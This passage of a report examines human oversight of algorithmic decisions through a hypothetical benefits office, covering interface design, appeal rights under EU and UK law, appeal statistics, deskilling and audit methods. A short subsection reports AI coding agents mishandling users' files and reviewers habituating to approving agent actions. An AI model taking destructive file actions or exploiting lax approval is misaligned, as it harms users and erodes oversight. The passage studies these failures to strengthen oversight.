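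Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The tutors felt free to work as they liked and found the workload manageable, but the task bored them and they could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

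For about the last three weeks, the researchers gave tutors a new interface that let them filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors and send messages to students. Tutors also received feedback on their comments, and the researchers used those comments once to revise the assistant's instructions. The tutors particularly valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which created a sense of community.

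The participants remained unsure whether their work mattered. They also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one tutor noticed treating something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can make a standard visible but that someone in charge has to set it. The study recorded how eight people experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they found. But it suggests that an office should tell its caseworkers what became of their overrides, because no filter will make up for never learning what happened to their comments.

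### The order in which to settle these choices

The designer should begin with the choices that later ones cannot repair. A good explanation is useless if the form lacks the right outcome, and deciding first achieves little if the caseworker cannot see the evidence. For the benefits office, a workable order is:

| Choice | What to settle | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outcomes and grounds | Every result and reason the law allows, plus a way to postpone | Caseworkers pick answers that contradict the file, or nobody ever uses a ground that the law allows |
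| 2. Evidence | Source documents with dates, including some that the tool did not use | Caseworkers sign without opening the documents, or keep looking things up in another system |
| 3. Timing | Which files require a first view before the recommendation appears | First views take a few seconds or are always the same |
| 4. Form of the recommendation | Category or probability, and whether to show confidence | The tool is wrong much more often than its scores imply, or caseworkers accept everything above a certain score |
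| 5. Reasons | Facts the caseworker can compare with the documents | Caseworkers accept more wrong recommendations with the reasons than without them |
| 6. Organisation of the work | Filters, saved files and contact with colleagues | Difficult files stay in the "saved" list, or caseworkers discuss cases through private channels |

How caseworkers move around the screen can provide an earlier warning. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports a study of 77 people who used a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who accepted more of it kept returning to the chatbot's answers throughout the task, while those who accepted less tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently once they had checked the answer. A caseworker who keeps returning to the recommendation but opens the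 bank statements only once may need a different screen.

Complaints are harder to interpret. Caseworkers may object to recording a first view because it wastes their time on simple files, or because it makes them think about difficult ones. The office can find out which by dropping the requirement for a random half of the simple files and checking whether more errors get through in that half than in the other.

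## Letting the affected person contest the decision

The caseworker's screen can show only what the office has on file. An applicant who lost her job in March knows that last year's tax record overstates her current income, and she may be the only person who does. *Review on request*, in which a person examines the case afresh after the affected person contests the decision, gives her a way to correct the error. A caseworker signs off every case, but a review takes place only if the applicant realises that something went wrong and asks for one.

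### From the refusal letter to the remedy

If the benefits tool recommends refusing this applicant because of the old tax record and a caseworker signs the refusal, several things have to go right before she gets her money.

The refusal letter has to tell the affected person that an algorithm helped prepare the decision and how to contest it. According to the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards*, some recruiters' privacy information was not specific or visible enough to inform candidates. The ICO wants employers to explain how they use a tool to make decisions, how accurate it is and what safeguards exist. People easily overlook a general privacy page, so the letter is a better place for this information.

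The affected person also needs reasons she can check. "Income above the limit" is useless to her because she does not know which income the office counted. "Monthly income of €1,450, from last year's tax record" lets her see at once if the office used the wrong figure.

Next, she must be able to add facts. She needs somewhere to send her dismissal letter and enough time to get a copy from her former employer. She couldn't submit the letter through an online form that accepts only payslips.

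Then someone has to examine the case afresh. The reviewer should be a person who did not sign the refusal, can see the whole file and the new evidence, and has the power to change the result. A reviewer who sees only the original score can only confirm that it was above the cut-off, and running the tool again on the same tax record will produce the same answer. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews social media platforms' decisions, has this difficulty with suspended accounts, because in the vast majority of those cases the platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content its reviewers need. Even a reviewer with the full file may anchor on the refusal, so it makes sense to read the applicant's evidence first.

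The reply should address what the affected person sent in. If the office replies only that it has reviewed the case and stands by its decision, she cannot tell whether anyone read her letter or whether it would be worth going to court.

Finally, reversing a wrong decision may not undo the harm it caused in the meantime. If the review takes eight weeks, the office can backdate the benefit to her application, but she may already have borrowed money or fallen behind on the rent. A hospital patient whose insurer approves rehabilitation a month late may have missed the weeks when it would have helped most. The office therefore needs to correct the decision and also ask how it harmed the person.

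### What an explanation has to contain

The EU's leading ruling on explanations arose after a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract for €10 a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that people have a right to an explanation of a solely automated decision about them. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people give their view of such a decision and contest it, and the Court reasoned that they cannot do this properly unless they understand why the decision was made.

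The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. The Court suggested that it may be sufficient to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For the benefits applicant, the explanation could read, "We would have granted your claim if your monthly income had been below €1,200."

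This kind of explanation works well for challenging wrong data, but less well for challenging a flawed method. A job candidate who learns that ten more points for "adaptability" would have got her an interview still cannot tell whether the score measures adaptability. CK also received a result that did not match the one the operator had used, and the Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

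Companies often reply that their method is a trade secret, as SCHUFA did. Under the ruling, a company that argues this must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The affected person may still never see the secret part and has to rely on an official to check it. The process can also take a long time. The Austrian court sent its questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg in 2022, and CK waited almost three years to learn what explanation she could demand, though most people would give up on a phone contract much sooner.

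### Which decisions people can contest

The right to contest depends on the kind of decision. Article 22C of the UK GDPR sets out the UK's safeguards for solely automated decisions. They do not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act has separate rules for online platforms, and the Platform Work Directive has rules for people who find work through apps.

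| Law | Decisions covered | What the affected person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated decisions with serious effects, if the organisation relies on contract or consent | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | The same, plus information about the decision |
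| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with serious effects that rely on most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Platforms' decisions about content and accounts | A free complaint, which the platform may not decide by automated means alone |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decisions about platform workers that an automated system takes or supports | An explanation, a contact person, and a review with a written reply |

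The GDPR and its UK counterpart give people rights over automated decisions, but these are hard to claim when an office believes its caseworkers are deciding. The applicant must then show that a caseworker hardly looked at her file, and she does not have the logs to prove it. People who claim benefits can usually appeal under ordinary administrative law, whether or not the office used an algorithm, but rejected job applicants often have no comparable right of appeal.

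Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem because it also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help. But it gives people only a right to an explanation, not to a new review of the decision. It is also unclear how useful it will be before December 2027, when the postponed rules for these high-risk systems begin to apply.

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may remove a post automatically and involve a person only after the user complains. Article 20(6) then requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Schwemer and Koivisto doubt that such a late review can undo the harm the removal has already caused. For instance, a post about tomorrow's demonstration is of little use if the platform restores it next week.

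### Platform workers and the deadline of 2 December 2026

The Platform Work Directive covers more of the steps than the other laws. Platforms must tell workers which kinds of decisions their systems make or support, what data and main parameters the systems use, and how much weight those parameters have. Job applicants must receive this information before selection begins.

Under Article 10, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This would rule out automatic temporary suspensions like those the Dutch regulator fined Uber for. The article does not specify how closely that person must look at the case, so a platform could still try to have employees approve suspensions in bulk. But it does require platforms to give the staff who oversee these systems the competence, training and authority to override them, and it protects those staff from dismissal or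 discipline for doing their job.

The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect, and the worker can discuss the facts with a contact person. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and well-founded written reply. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights or, if that is no longer possible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use.

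The deadlines are poorly coordinated. The platform must correct its decision within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision", but its reply is due two weeks after the request. If that wording refers to the original suspension, a driver who complains on day ten may not get a reply until day 24, ten days after the deadline for correction. A national law could clarify this.

Few countries had such a law by the deadline. In late November, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had incorporated the directive, and eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Lithuania had also incorporated it by the deadline, according to an EUobserver survey that 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) summarises. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and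 Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive.

Laws that are passed late may also offer weak protection. In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute warns that the Czech government could use the directive to reduce protection in other areas of labour law.

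An EU directive is an instruction to governments, so a driver in Germany generally cannot enforce it against a private platform until Germany passes its own law. The European Commission can take states that miss the deadline to court, and Human Rights Watch points out that judges fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a different directive. In the meantime, drivers in most of the EU have to rely on the GDPR and show that the decision was solely automated.

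### How often contesting works

The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US Medicare programme. Its insurers require advance approval for many treatments. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, reports in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) that the six largest insurers refused 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the refusals that patients or their doctors appealed.

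The number of people who benefited from appeals can be estimated for 2024 but not for 2025, because the 2025 data do not include the number of appeals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, or about 470,000, and won at least partly in 80.7% of the appeals. They therefore won about 380,000 full or partial reversals, or 9% of all refusals, while more than 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. The 2025 success rate of 67% covers fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% does not mean that appeals became less successful.

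Results also vary with the type of care. The US health department's inspector general examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The resulting report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, found that people appealed 18% of refusals and that insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. Insurers reversed 97% of appealed refusals by naviHealth, the company that told staff to keep patients' stays close to an algorithm's projection. But they reversed only 43% of appealed refusals for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to ASHE, a professional society for hospital engineers.

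None of these figures separates refusals that an algorithm helped prepare from other refusals. A reversal also does not always mean that the insurer misjudged the case. KFF notes that some original requests may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied on appeal. The process would still have failed in those cases, because the patient waited for care, but a better algorithm would not fix that problem.

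#### Complaints about online platforms

Complaints are far more numerous under the Digital Services Act. Users have contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). One minute of human review per complaint would have taken 2.75 million hours. The Commission does not report how much time anyone spent, so it is unclear how many complaints received a fresh examination.

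A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body for free or for a small fee. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that one of these bodies, the Berlin-based User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. Eder and Russo work for User Rights.

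The 84.4% is less impressive than it looks because many complainants won by default. In disputes over restricted content, User Rights based 66% of its decisions on missing information that the platform was supposed to supply, and nearly all of those went to the complainant by default. Appeals Centre Europe could review the content in about 3,000 of its decisions and sided with the user in 59% of those. In over 7,000 others, it could not see the content and issued a default decision.

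Winning a complaint does not guarantee a result either, because the decisions are not binding. People who complained to User Rights about TikTok got what they wanted in 69% of cases, compared with less than 7% for Meta's platforms. An organisation that reports only how often its reviewers side with complainants could therefore be hiding how little changes afterwards.

### Why people who appeal are not typical

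The nursing-facility figures do not show that 95% of the refusals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, good records or a doctor who will write the letter. But someone who is seriously ill, reads the language poorly or assumes that the computer must be right may accept a refusal that a reviewer would overturn.

Of every 100 refusals, people appealed 18 and insurers reversed about 17. If all the unappealed refusals were correct, 17% of all refusals were mistaken. If the unappealed refusals were mistaken as often as the appealed ones, the share was 95%. The reversal rate cannot narrow this range, so finding the true share would require re-examining a random sample of the unappealed refusals.

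The ease of appealing also affects who appeals. A complaint to a social media platform may take only a few clicks, so people probably submit more hopeless complaints, which would lower the reversal rate. A difficult procedure discourages all but the most determined people and can make the reversal rate look excellent.

Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 40 people in a week, 10% of them contest the decision, and reviewers correct three-quarters of those cases. Four people contest, three get their benefit, and 37 remain wrongly refused. The office can report a reversal rate of 75% if nobody else appeals, but the rate falls to 25% if eight people it rightly refused also appeal and lose, even though the same three people get their benefit.

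The office could try to help more of the 40 in several ways:

| | Wrongly refused | Contest | Corrected on review | Still wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present position | 40 | 4 | 3 | 37 |
| Reviewers never miss an error | 40 | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| Three times as many people contest | 40 | 12 | 9 | 31 |
| Office repairs a fault behind half of the errors | 20 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 18 or 19 |

Perfect reviewers would help only one more person. A clearer letter and a simpler form might help six more, if they tripled the number of people who appeal. Both are worthwhile, but repairing the fault would spare 20 people the wrong refusal.

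Review on request also takes little staff time mainly because few people ask for it. If reading a file afresh and writing a reply takes half an hour, four appeals a week take two hours. If the office refused 300 people and all of them appealed, the reviews would take up all of the caseworkers' 9,000 minutes.

### Having choices but no say in the decision

Even someone who knows how to appeal may be able to argue only within limits that the system has already set. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that people can have plenty of options and still lack the room to "understand, question, and reshape" a decision. Ji builds on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's idea of "opting", which means making a choice that changes a person's life, is hard to undo and closes off other paths. She contrasted this with drifting into a future without really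 facing the choice.

Ji thinks AI systems can make drifting into a path look like choosing it. A system ranks careers, judges who is suitable or classifies what a family needs, and the person then applies, complies or does not appeal. This looks like a free decision, although the system has already determined which paths seem realistic. Ji criticises research on human oversight for focusing on the professional who uses the system instead of the person subject to it. Research on how people can reverse an unfavourable decision comes closer to addressing this problem, but it usually treats the goal, such as getting a loan or a university place, as already set.

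The Polish job centres did not use sophisticated AI. Even so, unemployed people could not challenge their profile, only choose among the programmes open to it.

Much of Ji's argument concerns choices made by people who are still working out what they want from life, whereas the benefits applicant knows she wants money for the rent. Two of the main examples are a security guard in China to whom a chatbot promised a publishing contract for his poems, and a student deciding whether to study computer science. Ji also offers no data on how often people have options but no real influence.

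The point about fixed targets still applies to the benefits office. Suppose the tool counts every payment into a bank account as income, including a loan from a sister. An explanation like the one the EU Court described would show the applicant that she would have qualified with €300 less income. She could prove that the payment was for €300, but the reviewer might have no power to decide that a loan should not count. The legislature sets the income limit, and a reviewer should not renegotiate it for each applicant. But if the software supplier decided to count loans as income, a reviewer who cannot question that choice cannot review the most important part of the decision.

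Ji also asks for "counterfactual reparation", which means restoring the options that a system's mistake closed off. It would include lasting records of the assumptions behind a recommendation, second chances, and help returning to a path the person had to leave. This goes further than back pay. If the Polish tool had wrongly excluded someone from a training course, the remedy would be a place on the next one.

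Affected people also need some influence before there is a decision to contest. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to seek workers' views when assessing the data protection risks of their systems, and to inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing a system or changing it substantially. If a platform has more than 250 workers in a country, it must pay the reasonable cost of an expert to help the representatives. Representatives can object to a rule that suspends drivers after a few bad reviews, while a driver who appeals can dispute only their own suspension.

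### Whether reversals lead to repairs

A defender of review on request can argue that most of its value goes beyond the three people who won their appeals. Their cases also produce precedents, reasons that others can use, and pressure to repair the tool. CK's dispute over €10 a month gave everyone in the EU a clearer right to an explanation, and the fine against Uber also began with drivers' complaints.

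Appeals can also reveal patterns that a single case would not. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 70% of the cases where they had left up content users reported as hate speech. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such results to clarify their policies, retrain moderators and adjust the thresholds of their automated systems. Outside review may also make organisations more careful earlier. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that this may encourage insurers to look closely at the first appeal.

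But pressure of this kind does not always lead to repairs. In every year from 2019 to 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than eight in ten of the refusals that people appealed. If the insurers had been learning from those reversals, we might expect their first decisions to improve and the rate to fall. They may have fixed some faults while new ones appeared. But an insurer might also be slow to fix faults because, although it pays for the treatment when a patient wins an appeal, it often saves that money when a patient gives up.

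The inspector general cited the 95% reversal rate in recommending that the agency in charge of Medicare address whatever is going wrong in the first reviews of nursing-facility requests. The agency neither agreed nor disagreed. The Platform Work Directive is stronger on this point, because a platform that has infringed a worker's rights must also prevent such decisions in future. The defender's reply is therefore convincing where somebody has a duty to act on reversals, but much weaker where the organisation can just pay the people who complain.

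The benefits office could give itself such a duty. After each successful appeal, the reviewer would record what went wrong and search for other refusals with the same fault. If old tax records caused 20 of the 40 wrong refusals, and two of the three successful appeals revealed this, the office could look up everyone it had refused based on a record from last year. It would probably find the other 18 and could reopen their cases without waiting for them to complain.

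## Checking that human review keeps working

Suppose the benefits office repairs the fault with old tax records and several others, and wrong recommendations fall from 100 a week to ten. Each caseworker still signs 200 files a week, but only about two now contain a wrong recommendation. After a few months of finding almost nothing, a caseworker who used to read every bank statement may stop opening them. The office might not notice, because it measured its caseworkers' performance when the tool was new and errors were common.

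### Why attention and skill fade

Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When a plant runs automatically, its operators have to watch for faults and take over if one occurs. But research had shown that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour when hardly anything changes. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

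Operators also lose the skill they need to take over. People remember best what they use often, so a former expert who only watches gradually becomes inexperienced again. Yet operators have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned from manual control, and that later generations of operators would lack them.

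She also questioned whether people can check a computer's decisions at all. If a company automates a decision because human judgement is not good enough, human judgement may not be good enough to check the result either. This objection is too strong for the benefits office, where a caseworker may have a newer bank statement than the tool. It has more force when a tool combines hundreds of factors into a prediction that nobody could make without it.

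The half-hour limit may not apply to casework either, since every file requires an answer. Airport screeners, who judge one X-ray image after another, are a closer comparison. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners with a heavy workload began to detect fewer prohibited items after ten minutes. Detection fell by only 2% at first, but then declined faster. The EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that researchers know little about how performance changes over time.

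### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths during some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. According to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience.

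The true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and AI may not have caused all of it. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least five millimetres.

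| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their improvement, but it almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven did few examinations in the last phase, and these three had found fewer growths than most of the others from the start. Neither group became significantly better or worse at working without AI.

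The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by between 11% and 47%. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a growth could have fallen by as much as 24% or risen by as much as 12%. A modest loss of skill would fit both results. The Polish doctors were also still using AI for other patients, so they may have got used to waiting for its prompts while still being able to manage without them.

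The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, a "reassuring signal". But *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

### Separating early effects from later ones

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that distinguish a tool's first impact from what happens as people get used to it. Suppose a large benefits agency divides its caseworkers into four groups and compares their decisions after a year:

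| Experience with the tool | Recommendation visible now? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 82% |
| None until now | Yes | 94% |
| A full year | Yes | 90% |
| A year, then withdrawn | No | 76% |

The *immediate effect* is the effect of the recommendation on someone who has never seen one before, here 94 − 82 = 12 percentage points. The *habituation effect* is the change after long use, 90 − 94 = −4 points. These add up to the *global effect*, the difference between always and never having the tool, which is 8 points. The *skilling effect* is the difference between people who have lost the tool and people who never had it, 76 − 82 = −6 points.

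A trial that lasted only a week would overstate the tool's benefit, at 12 points instead of 8. Hiding the recommendation in random files after a year would overstate it even more, at 14 points (90 − 76), because the caseworkers' unaided decisions have worsened. So the method the office used to measure influence becomes less reliable the longer its caseworkers have had the tool.

Wang and Baiocchi propose that some users always have the tool, some never have it, and the rest gain and lose it at different times. Five caseworkers are too few for this design, but the office can measure their accuracy before installing the tool and test them again without it each year.

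In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) also wants agencies to test users after repeated exposure. In his experiments, people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors.

### Approving an AI agent's actions all day

People who use AI agents to develop software get some of the most frequent requests for review. An agent works in many steps, such as writing code, changing files and running commands, and often asks the user to approve a step before taking it. A user can get hundreds of these requests in one session.

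*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request gave users too little information, for instance by naming a script without showing what it would do.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes halved to 5.6%. Comments on individual lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

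Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit combined with a growing workload. But the agents also received updates during those months, and better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments too. The study did not count the faults in the code, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Even in their latest reviews, people approved only 42%, so they were not simply approving everything.

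Users can approve more actions automatically without reducing their oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They may be saving their attention for the steps that matter. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, so software companies should not treat those clicks as a preference.

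Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities people need to do it. They want developers to interrupt users at strategic points, and employers to rotate the work and preserve people's skills.

### Planting cases with known answers

An organisation can use cases whose right answer it already knows to find out whether frequent approval reflects justified trust or inattention. Many airports do this with *threat image projection*. The software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags, and records whether the screener reports it. Screeners who report the item learn at once that it was fake and inspect the bag again without it. The fakes also help keep screeners alert, because people are worse at spotting things they rarely see.

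*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who found more of the planted images were also better at catching testers who tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. But each screener had to be shown about 100 planted images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. For tests with consequences for individuals, the researchers recommend at least 80% and ideally more than 90%. Their formula implies about 170 images per screener for 80% and almost 390 for 90%.

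#### How many cases are enough

If a caseworker catches 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%, the true rate could be from about 48% to 85%. If the caseworker catches 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. Using ten times as many planted errors shrinks the range only to about a third of its width, because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

Detecting a decline is harder still because both measurements are uncertain. A fall from 140 to 120 out of 200 is just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but a fall from 14 to 9 out of 20 could easily be chance.

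If the benefits office plants 20 errors a week, each caseworker gets four. The office as a whole reaches 200 in ten weeks, but a single caseworker needs almost a year. The office can therefore learn fairly quickly that its review is getting worse, but it takes much longer to learn which caseworkers' reviews are getting worse. At nine minutes per file, the planted cases take up 180 of the 9,000 minutes a week, and someone also has to write them.

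#### What planted cases miss, and whom they can harm

Planted cases test only for errors that someone in the office has thought of. They also have to look real. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners considered about a third of the fake images unrealistic. The office should also plant some correct recommendations in unusual files, because otherwise a caseworker who overrides everything would get a perfect score.

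Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Airports avoid this problem because a fake gun doesn't make the X-ray machine look faulty, but a planted wrong recommendation makes the benefits tool look less reliable. If the tool makes ten errors a week, planting 20 more triples the number caseworkers can see, and they may start overriding good recommendations. Telling them immediately after each planted case that it was a test should limit the loss of trust.

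Planting cases also means deceiving employees. This is easier to defend if they know that the office does it and how it uses the scores. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which would be unfair to a caseworker scored on only 20 cases. Applicants need protection too, so the planted files should belong to invented people and the software must stop any letter or payment before it goes out. Protecting people is harder in a hospital, where staff might leave a real patient to deal with an invented emergency.

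### Deciding some files without the recommendation

The office can test whether caseworkers could still do the job alone by hiding the recommendation in 20 random files a week and having an experienced colleague check the decisions. Planted errors do not show this. Repeating the test throughout the year shows whether unaided accuracy is falling and gives caseworkers practice. Bainbridge similarly suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. At 20 minutes per file, the 20 decisions take 400 minutes a week, plus the colleague's time.

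Applicants in the sample could be worse off. If caseworkers are wrong in 18% of files without the tool and 6% with it, they make three or four errors in 20 unaided files instead of about one. The office can reduce this risk by showing caseworkers the recommendation after they have decided, and settling any disagreement before the letter goes out. This check will still miss an error if the tool, the caseworker and the colleague all rely on the same outdated record.

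When an office handles too many cases to check each one, it often re-examines a sample after the decisions have taken effect. The EDPS objects that this may be too late to prevent harm, and that errors outside the sample go unnoticed. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the tool's confidence is low. Such a sample will contain more errors than usual, so the office has to correct for this when estimating its overall error rate.

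### Adding a second reader

A second person can review a file in sequence, after seeing the first person's decision, or in parallel, without seeing that decision. The EDPS considers sequential review suitable when there is time to deliberate, and points out that parallel review prevents the first judgement from influencing the second.

If two readers each catch 60% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. In practice they will probably catch fewer, because the same errors are hard for both to spot. If both see the tool's recommendation first, it may mislead them both.

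Parallel reading also gives an estimate of how many errors both readers missed. Suppose one reader finds 12 errors in a batch, the other finds ten, and eight of the errors are found by both. The second reader has found eight of the first reader's 12, or two-thirds. If the second reader's ten errors are also two-thirds of all the errors in the batch, the total is about 15. Together the readers found 14, so by this estimate they missed one. The true number is probably higher, because errors that are hard for one reader to spot tend to be hard for the other.

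Reading all 1,000 files twice would double the work. Rereading only the 300 refusals would take 2,700 minutes a week, almost a third of the caseworkers' time, and would not catch mistaken grants.

### Watching the logs

Logs cover every file and cost almost nothing, so they are useful for noticing changes. Yu and colleagues recommend checking the work of reviewers who approve many cases in a row. A caseworker who normally overrides one file in 20 has less than a 1% chance of approving any particular 100 files in a row without an override. But if the tool is wrong only once in 1,000 files, runs like this are normal.

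Recorded times can also mislead. In the study of code reviewers, the median time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code was waiting in a queue rather than because reviewers were taking more care. A sudden change in the logs is therefore a reason to run one of the other checks before drawing conclusions about a caseworker.

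### Outside audits and legal duties

An outside auditor may notice problems that everyone in the office has come to accept, such as a manager who discourages overrides. The EDPS wants regular audits to examine how much users rely on the tool, when they see its output, whether the screen helps them and whether the organisation encourages them to challenge it. But an audit covers only one period and depends on access, which Eticas did not get for VioGén.

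Auditors lack a settled standard for judging human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing whether an organisation meets Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that users have attended a course on automation bias and that the system has a stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) similarly proposes confirming that a person can take control of the system at any time, but none of these checks shows whether users notice errors.

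An auditor can instead observe users at work and count how many errors they detect and correctly override. This gives much better evidence, but it requires expertise and money, and the results may not apply to another workplace or the next version of the software. Some duties also have no agreed right answer to test against, because definitions of fairness conflict. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

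They suggest an organisation could start with a checklist and move on to testing if the results are unclear. That would save money, but it could miss the most worrying cases. An office whose caseworkers have all taken the course and then stopped opening files would pass the checklist easily, so nobody would test them.

### Institutionalised distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux proposed in 2023 that organisations should plan for the possibility that their human overseers are biased or make mistakes. He calls this "institutionalised distrust", after the idea that democracies earn trust by building in checks on those in power. The EDPS summarises his six principles:

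- **Justification.** The organisation explains in a report why it needs the system and what it expects from it.
- **Periodic mandates.** Overseers serve for limited terms or rotate.
- **Collective decisions.** Several people or bodies take part in oversight.
- **Limited competence.** Each overseeing body has a narrow mandate, so none can take over the whole process.
- **Accountability.** People can challenge the oversight in court.
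- **Transparency.** The organisation discloses how its oversight works, including the results of any tests.

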